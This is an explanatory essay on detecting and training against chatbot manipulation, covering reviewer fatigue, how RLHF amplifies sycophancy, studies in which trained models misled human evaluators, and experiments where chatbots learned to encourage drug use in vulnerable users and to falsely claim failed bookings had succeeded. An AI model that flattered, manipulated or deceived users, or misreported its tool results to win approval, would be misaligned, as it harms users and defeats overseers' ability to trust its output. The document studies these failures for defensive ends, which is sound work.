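The chatbot looks most influential in finance partly because the finance cards were weak. They strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of participants, compared with 58% for the health cards. Under explicit steering, the chatbot strengthened the beliefs of more participants in health (59%) than in finance (49%), although flipped beliefs were more common in finance, even in absolute terms. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

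One health result was in the opposite direction. Under non-explicit steering, 50% of participants strengthened their belief, fewer than with the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Consistent with this, participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other two domains.

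The most useful comparison for reviewers comes from public policy, the only domain where the researchers counted cues. The judge model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. For example, 56% of participants under explicit steering strengthened their belief, against 55% under non-explicit steering, and 175 of 1,193 donated, against 174 of 1,192. If cues were what changed people's minds, the explicit steering group should have moved noticeably further. Explicit steering did strengthen more beliefs in finance and health, and it flipped more in health, but without a count of cues in those domains, it is impossible to tell whether cues were responsible.

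Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, weren't corrected for the number of tests, and don't establish cause. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. Still, a team that ranked conversations by their appeals to fear could put the people who had resisted at the top of its list.

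Some of the weak connection could be due to the judge model, since unreliable labels make real correlations look weaker. Unreliable labels are a less convincing explanation for the difference between 30.3% and 8.8%, because the researchers told the model being tested to use cues in only one of the two conditions. So I think the main lesson for detection is that reading transcripts, however skilfully, cannot replace measuring what happens to people. Counting cues is still worthwhile for finding process harm.

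Asking the participants would not have been a good substitute either. In the policy studies, they rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 under explicit steering and 4.25 under non-explicit steering, though they found the explicitly steered chatbot a little less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). In health, they rated the explicitly steered chatbot as more helpful (3.16 against 2.71).

Simulated participants cost less than real ones, and using them avoids exposing people to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play people with different levels of knowledge and resistance, and found manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates are more than twice those in the real conversations, though explicit steering produced more cues in both settings. The researchers think the difference is probably due to real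 and simulated participants behaving differently in conversation. When they told the model being tested only to help the simulated person decide, the judge model still found cues in 1.9% of replies. Some of those may be false flags, which matter more when the rate is so low. Such simulations can help developers compare two sets of instructions, but they are a poor guide to how often real users will encounter manipulation.

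How readily people changed their beliefs and behaviour also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money. These comparisons combine the chatbot and card conditions, so they do not show how susceptible each population is to the chatbot alone.

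The results of these experiments may not generalise far. Moving an imaginary $1,000 is much easier than moving one's savings, and only a few dollars of real money were at stake. The researchers supplied the covert goals, so the results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would adopt such a goal by itself. They compared cues with influence in only one domain and for one model. No group talked to a chatbot without a covert goal, so part of the advantage over the cards may come from having a conversation.

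### What hours of reading do to reviewers

A reviewer's judgement can also change over the course of a day. The students who labelled film dialogues usually worked in long sessions, and they reported that fatigue made them see manipulation where they otherwise would not have. If this happens to all the reviewers, the error is systematic.

People who supervise AI agents seem to err in the other direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe approval fatigue, in which users face so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve, and a loss of vigilance, in which people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing. Over a longer period, people who leave a task to a machine may lose the skill they would need to check the machine's work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge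 called this an irony of automation, because an operator becomes less prepared for a system to fail as the system becomes more capable.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents produce more than people can properly review. It warns that saturation can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A reviewer who approves everything because the agent is doing well looks much like one who has stopped reading.

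Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of varying strength. Some comes from research on automation, which goes back decades and includes work on people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. For skill decay, they cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. They also cite a study by Passi and others of experienced developers supervising coding agents. The developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other sources are much weaker, including a blog post, an anonymous Reddit post and an online encyclopedia whose author is not publicly identified.

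They go further than this evidence, arguing that overseeing AI agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires, and that current ways of building and deploying agents make this worse. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't establish how large or lasting the decline will be.

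It is also unclear how much of this applies to people who read chatbot transcripts. They do the reading themselves, so skill decay seems less of a worry unless software begins to do most of it. Loss of vigilance seems more likely, because at a prevalence of 0.076%, a reviewer who reads a hundred transcripts a day will see a case about once every thirteen working days. The students' oversensitivity may not carry over to this job, because around two-thirds of their dialogues were manipulative.

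Employers can check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. Similarly, someone could add transcripts known to contain manipulation, and harmless ones that look suspicious, to the ten reviewers' queue to estimate how often each reviewer misses manipulation or flags a harmless transcript. The planted manipulation would have to be as subtle as the real kind, or the test would overestimate how much the reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. They caution that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

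## What happens when a model is trained on judgements it can sway?

When developers train a chatbot on people's judgements, the replies that people wrongly approve of become more common.

### How approval becomes a reward

Suppose the man with the savings asks about the riskier fund again, and the chatbot drafts two replies. One describes the fund's fees and its worst year, and advises him to wait. The other praises his feel for money and warns him that people who hesitate miss out. A paid rater has two minutes to choose the better reply. A preference model learns from many such choices how to score any reply, and the chatbot is trained with that score as its reward.

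Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply, its score is about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. The score does not show whether raters preferred a reply for its good advice or for its flattery.

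The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the effect in the ideal case where training reaches its optimum. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.) A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

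A score difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5^β. Suppose that the chatbot originally flattered people in 1% of its replies, and that all flattering replies share one score and all other replies share another. It would then flatter people in 7% of replies at β = 5, 37% at β = 10 and 97% at β = 20, even though raters never preferred flattery by more than 60 to 40.

The chatbot can learn to manipulate people without intending to, because it sometimes flatters them by chance and training makes whatever scored well more likely. This also means that training in this idealised form can only amplify what the chatbot already does occasionally. If it almost never endorses a false belief, training will hardly raise the rate at first.

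When training pushes a model only weakly towards high-scoring replies, sycophancy increases if replies that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than replies that correct it. When the push is strong, a few endorsing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average, so a developer who compared only the averages could wrongly conclude that the training was safe. Much the same happens if a developer leaves the chatbot unchanged, has it draft many replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues found that such score differences were common in their experiments, some of which used biases they had introduced themselves, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

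*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. The paper also argues that preference models can absorb biases from other sources. For example, if tired raters judge differently from fresh ones, training could amplify that difference too.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of replies that agree with the user by just enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. To apply this penalty, developers need an automatic way to detect agreement, which is fairly easy when the user has stated a belief. A similar penalty for manipulation would require a reliable detector of manipulation, which the ten reviewers lack.

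### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging a model's output. It uses two tasks with known answers, so that correctness and approval can be measured separately.

The reading task used long passages, each with a question and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through a freelance platform, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

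The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One got its reward from a preference model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots, and the other from a model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. For programming, the researchers did not have enough human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was a fair imitation of how people check code, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

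Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved the output more often. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
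| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With only two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. In the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. When the trained reading model argued for a wrong answer, it contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

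The same could happen to the ten reviewers. Planting known cases of manipulation in their queue measures how often they miss manipulation by the model that produced those cases. After that model goes through another round of training on human approval, the reviewers may miss more of its manipulation, and the old planted transcripts would not reveal the change.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the programs in this experiment.

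Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but not for reaching the correct answer. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which by another language model's estimate was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

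They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the new instructions seem to explain part of the difference. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found milder problems in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

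The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that companies with less computing power may also cut long inputs. But their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

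There is still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after its developers train it with a reward that isn't checked against the facts. We don't yet know how often ordinary training has this effect. But such a reward may be quite common where manipulation is concerned. A rater who compares two replies about the savings probably doesn't know the fund's terms, and never learns what happened to the man's money.

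### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgements of paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, comes from the person in the conversation, who may have revealed a lot about themselves.

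Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on such feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones, then ran another round.

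In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and could not see that the booking tool had failed. Others asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked political questions that revealed their own opinion.

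When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed. It learned to do this without being told to by the researchers, because its replies varied at random and training reinforced the ones users rated highly.

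Real users would not all reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who did. The background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when other details distinguished the two groups, so the result did not depend on the hints about gullibility. Training like this could produce a case like that of the four people with nineteen manipulative conversations each.

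Average scores conceal this behaviour for two reasons. If the chatbot manipulates all of the 2% and nobody else, an average over all users changes by only two percentage points. If a standard test contains none of the details that identify those users, the score may not change at all. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training. These scores often didn't change even when all users had rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect outputs from the same kinds of conversations they used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

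The researchers tried two ways of preventing the problem. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved scores on the public tests. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

They also had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a list of written principles or a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline replies that the judge had let through. In the booking conversations, it stopped claiming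 false successes and instead talked users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A reviewer would have much more trouble recognising that as manipulation.

The chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable source of evidence either. When the researchers had it reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful plan as good for the user. It sometimes explicitly considered deceiving users for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

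The main weakness of these experiments is that language models played the users and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The researchers admit that the set-up for harmful advice was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in other models, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their argument requires only that some real users reward harmful replies, and there is now evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This does not prove that the users were manipulated, because some may want to leave decisions to the chatbot. People who click a feedback button are also not a random sample of users. But a developer who trained on those clicks would be rewarding such conversations.

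### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT, which then had around 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. This explanation fits the mechanism well, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the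 changes.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI does not say how many there were, but even one in ten thousand weekly users would be 50,000 people.

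Experienced OpenAI staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model before release, and some reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process included no specific test for it.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update that its tests and users favoured. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is understandable. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and remarks that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky.

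A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the replies. With more users, OpenAI would have measured the same misleading approval more precisely. The expert testers were in a better position because they knew the company's written principles for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and had time to compare the model's behavior with them. But one episode isn't enough to judge how much weight testers' unease deserves in general. We would need to know how often they feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

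By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and considered an extra phase in which volunteers would try new models early. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people soon regret, but it will help less when a user still likes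 the chatbot after months of being manipulated.

### Does feedback from AI avoid the problem?

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. Sharma and colleagues say developers now often add synthetic data, which language models generate from written principles, although human feedback is still central. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by testing code or verifying a proof.

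Replacing human raters with an automatic check doesn't help much if the check misses the same errors they do. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, no human rated anything during training. But the reward was based on a few easy tests, to mimic how people usually check programs, and the trained model still misled human evaluators. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

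Nobody has an equivalent of a full test suite for manipulation, so a judge model would have to provide the reward. If its developers trained it on human comparisons, it may have learned the raters' preference for replies that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless sometimes favoured replies with more potential for disempowerment. A judge model that reads only the transcript is also missing the same facts as a human who reads it. For example, it can't tell that a booking failed if the transcript leaves out the tool's error message. Developers can give the judge model written principles that describe what to look for, but it still has to recognise the behaviour.

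A judge model has some advantages. It doesn't get tired, developers can give it information that the user lacks, and it isn't the person the reply is meant to please. In the therapy conversations, GPT-4o-mini usually classified encouragement of drug use as harmful, even though the simulated users had rewarded it. It was much less reliable on the subtler behaviour in the booking conversations.

Once developers use a judge model's verdicts in training, however, the manipulative replies that remain will tend to be the ones the judge misses. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the training data and to measure most of the results, so their figures may understate how much harmful behaviour was left. A developer who filters with one judge model should check the trained chatbot with something else, such as a different judge model or people who have enough time and information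 to investigate each case.

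## Is it better to collect more labels or better ones?

For the price of one investigation by someone with enough time and information to be thorough, a company could buy dozens of two-minute verdicts. The better choice depends on what mistakes the quick raters make, and on whether the company wants to measure how often a system manipulates people, compare two systems or train a chatbot.

### Two hundred careful labels against 100,000 quick ones

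Suppose manipulation occurs in 10% of a chatbot's conversations, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Quick raters miss 40% of the cases and never flag a harmless conversation. On average they report a rate of 6%, and reading more conversations, or even all of them, would not correct the error.

Statisticians divide the error of such an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

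Bias is the systematic error, here 4 percentage points. Variance measures how much individual labels scatter around their average. For yes-or-no labels, it is p(1 − p), where p is the share that are yes. Dividing the variance by the number of labels, n, gives the random part of the error, which shrinks as n grows.

With 100,000 quick labels, the random part of the error is less than 0.1 points, but the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 4.0 points. The company would report a rate of 6%, plus or minus 0.15 points. The true rate is far outside that margin because the margin covers only random error.

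Careful raters who miss only 5% of cases report an average rate of 9.5% when the true rate is 10%, a bias of half a point. With 200 labels, their random error is about 2.07 points, which combines with the bias to give a typical error of about 2.1 points. They would give a better estimate than quick raters for the same money even if each careful label cost 500 times as much as a quick one. About 55 careful labels are enough to match the quick raters' accuracy, however many labels the quick raters produce.

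The careful raters lose much of this advantage when manipulation is rare. At a prevalence of 0.076%, 200 careful labels would most likely include no cases. The quick raters would still underestimate the prevalence by 40%, but that is an error of only 0.03 percentage points, and the careful raters would need about 7,900 labels to match it. So a company that wants to measure rare manipulation needs a fair number of labels as well as good ones. If it knew that the quick raters missed exactly 40% of cases, it could divide their figure by 0.6, but to learn what share they miss, it needs careful labels for some of the same conversations.

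### What a majority vote can fix

Teams commonly use majority votes to remove raters' random errors. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time.

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a general limit on how often the majority is wrong:

P(majority wrong) ≤ 2e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2)

Here n is the number of raters and η is their average error rate, which has to be below one half. The limit is loose, at 27% for the 101 raters when the true figure is about 2%. But the formula shows how quickly the number of raters needed grows as they get closer to guessing. Raters who are right 51% of the time have only a tenth of the advantage over a coin flip that raters who are right 60% of the time have, so a company needs a hundred times as many of them, about 10,000, for the same reliability.

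Suppose a reply is manipulative and the manipulation works on the raters, so each is right with probability 0.4. The majority of 101 raters is then wrong about 98% of the time, and adding more raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

A team might not notice this, because the raters' average accuracy can still look good. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on nine conversations out of ten and 40% of the time on the tenth, which averages 85%. With 101 votes on each conversation, the majority will almost always be right on the nine and wrong on the tenth. If the tenth is where the chatbot manipulates most skilfully, voting has removed errors from the easy cases but made them more likely in the important one.

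The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If none of them knows the fund's terms, they will all tend to accept the same false claim about its fees, and a hundred raters will be little more accurate than one.

### Which of two detectors is better?

Sometimes a developer needs only a ranking, not a rate, such as when it wants to keep the better of two programs for detecting manipulation. With a budget of 3,000 labels, it could label 3,000 conversations once, or label 1,000 conversations three times and take the majority label for each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, if the budget is large enough, the developer is more likely to identify the better program by labeling each conversation once. Benchmark designers commonly collect several labels per example instead.

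Only conversations on which the programs disagree affect the ranking, and each label on one of those gives a point to one program. In the simplest case, where everyone's errors are independent, the better program's expected lead per conversation is (2q − 1)ε, where q is the probability that a label is right and ε is the true difference in accuracy. If q = 0.6, the lead is 0.2ε. Taking the majority of three votes on each conversation raises the accuracy of the labels to 0.648 and the lead to 0.296ε, which is 1.48 times as much. Using those votes to label three times as many conversations instead makes the lead √3, or about 1.73, times as large relative to the random error. Three votes multiply the lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5, so in this case they always help less than tripling the number of conversations.

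This comparison uses only upper limits on the chance of picking the wrong program, so it isn't quite a proof. The full proof relies on Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the chance of a misleading average falls as a sample grows. The proof applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also checked more than four billion combinations of values numerically and found no exceptions.

They assume that raters are more often right than wrong on every item. They define the correct label as the answer most people in the whole pool of raters would give, so an error that most raters share does not count as an error. They also assume that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better program gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. Both assumptions can fail with manipulation.

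Suppose programs A and B disagree about 1,000 conversations, and A is right about 600 of them and B about the other 400. If raters label 80% of each group correctly, their labels agree with A on 560 conversations and with B on 440. But A may be better because it recognises subtle manipulation, which raters also find hard to spot. If they correctly label only 65% of the 600 conversations A got right, and still 80% of the 400 B got right, their labels favour B by 530 to 470. Labelling more conversations once each would then make the team more confident in wrongly choosing B.

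Voting would help here. If nine raters vote on each conversation, the labels become about 83% accurate on A's conversations and 98% on B's, and A narrowly wins. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that voting can reverse the result. But if the manipulation sways most raters, and they are right about only 30% of A's conversations, B wins by 740 to 260 and voting increases its lead. The risk is greatest if B's developers trained it on the same raters' labels, because B may have learned their mistakes.

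Dorner and Hardt advise benchmark designers to work on quality first, by collecting several labels for each item in a small sample and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and assign items to people with the right expertise. Once the remaining errors are random, they recommend collecting one label per item, except when someone needs a precise error rate and not just a ranking.

Dorner and Hardt's theorem concerns programs that have already been trained. For training a classifier, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, inserted labelling errors into a collection of handwritten digits at controlled rates and found that relabelling old examples becomes more important than adding new ones as labels get noisier. Other experiments that Dorner and Hardt cite suggest the opposite for language models with realistic label noise, so there seems to be no general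 rule.

### Can a model learn past its teachers' mistakes?

A model does not necessarily copy the errors in its training labels. If the errors follow no pattern, it may learn the rule behind the correct labels and ignore the incorrect ones. A large language model may also have learned much about the subject beforehand, so the labels only have to show it which question to answer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They wanted to know what will happen when people supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they had a small language model play the part of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share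 of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, and almost nothing with the weakest teachers. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's preference models, students usually recovered only about 10%. Of the three, this is the task closest to rating replies for manipulation.

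Burns and colleagues could often improve on this. In one method, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked everywhere, and recovery for the preference models remained far from complete.

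More labels from a weak teacher can even make the student less accurate. With unlimited data, a student trained to match its teacher's labels should copy them perfectly, errors included. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the preference-model students' accuracy often rose at first and then fell before they had finished one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly shows mathematically that the teacher's quality limits the student and that training for too long makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

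How many of its teacher's mistakes a student copies seems to depend on what kind of mistakes they are. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of them, probably because the teachers were small models, whose mistakes are haphazard and hard to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be much easier to copy, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing will have learned a lot about how people judge things. A model can learn a simple rule such as "people approve of replies that praise them" from few examples. On the other hand, a model trained on text about manipulation may recognise it better than the people who label its replies, but the labels have to bring out what it has learned about manipulation rather than about people's preferences.

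Another limitation of their experiments is that the large models had already been trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made good performance artificially easy to bring out.

### Dividing a budget

Burns and colleagues took the quality of the labels as given. In practice, a developer can buy a mix of weak and correct labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mix in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. A language model with half a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. They trained Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard tests of language understanding and knowledge.

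The best mix of weak and correct labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, spending everything on weak labels worked best, because 64 correct labels were too few to teach the model the task. With $1,024 or more, the budget generally covered enough correct labels, and adding weak ones didn't help. In between, training on many weak labels first and then correcting the model with some good ones worked best.

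The table shows the highest average accuracy at each budget for three of the tasks. In the third column, the model's instructions also included two labelled examples.

| Budget | Accuracy | With two examples | Best share of weak labels, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | all |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | none |

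The two examples improved accuracy by up to five points without costing more, presumably because they prompted the model to use what it had already learned about the task. The examples could be weakly labelled, but the labels used for training mattered much more. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs, which was typically two or three points and sometimes more. The confidence method that worked well for Burns and colleagues did not help here.

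Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 92% right after training on about ten examples, though OpenAI's other training may have prepared it unusually well for this test. If this pattern holds, developers of larger models should spend more of their budget on label quality.

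These results favour cheap labels more than experiments with manipulation probably would. The weak labels came from a model trained on correct answers to the same task, and nobody was trying to influence it. If a weak labeller preferred flattering replies, the first stage of training would teach the model to flatter, and training on the good labels would have to undo that. Mallen and Belrose also did not test for accuracy above 99%. A manipulation detector needs to be at least that accurate on harmless conversations, or false alarms will far outnumber the real cases.

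### How much data will alignment need?

How carefully a company can label its data depends on how many labels it needs. In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Hilton asked how many it will take to align AI systems, which means getting them to behave as people intend. If training takes a very large number of labels, developers have to delegate the work, so they must choose and train labellers, check their labels, and guard against deliberate errors. If a small number is enough, experts can scrutinise each label, and developers could even consult the public about individual examples.

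Future models might need either a small or a large amount of very good data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Mallen and Belrose later found too, and perhaps only the last rounds of training need very good data. A capable enough model might even work out most of what people want by itself and need human labels only to recognise that this is its goal. On the other hand, reinforcement learning is slow because a single reward carries little information. Models that learn simple video games from scratch need tens or hundreds of millions of attempts to play them very well. Developers will also want future models to do harder and more specialised work, and may have to show them more about how to do it. Hilton leans towards a small amount but leaves the question open.

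He describes part of alignment as a data quality problem. If the training data consistently favours good behaviour over bad, developers are at least training the system towards the right target. One commenter objected that by this reasoning alignment is also a cosmic ray problem, since the right rays hitting a processor would produce a well-behaved system. Nobody can obtain perfect labels for everything, and even a system trained on perfect labels would be reliable only in situations like those in its training. On this view, developers must choose the data and the training method together so that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Another commenter added that many ways of behaving can fit the same labels equally well.

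Hilton replied that he had meant only the target of training, not how a system behaves in new situations, and that several promising approaches to alignment would fail in practice if the data were poor. Labels that reward flattery give a chatbot the wrong target. But the chatbot that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained manipulated only the 2% of users who rewarded it, so even perfectly correct labels on its conversations with everyone else could not have distinguished it from an honest chatbot.

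In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris suggests that if larger models need fewer examples in reinforcement learning, developers of early, very powerful systems may do best with far fewer and much more expensive labels than they use today. Producing 100,000 two-minute labels takes about 3,300 hours. In the same time, experts could carry out 1,100 three-hour investigations, in which they look up the fund's terms, compare the advice the chatbot gave different customers, and discuss borderline cases.

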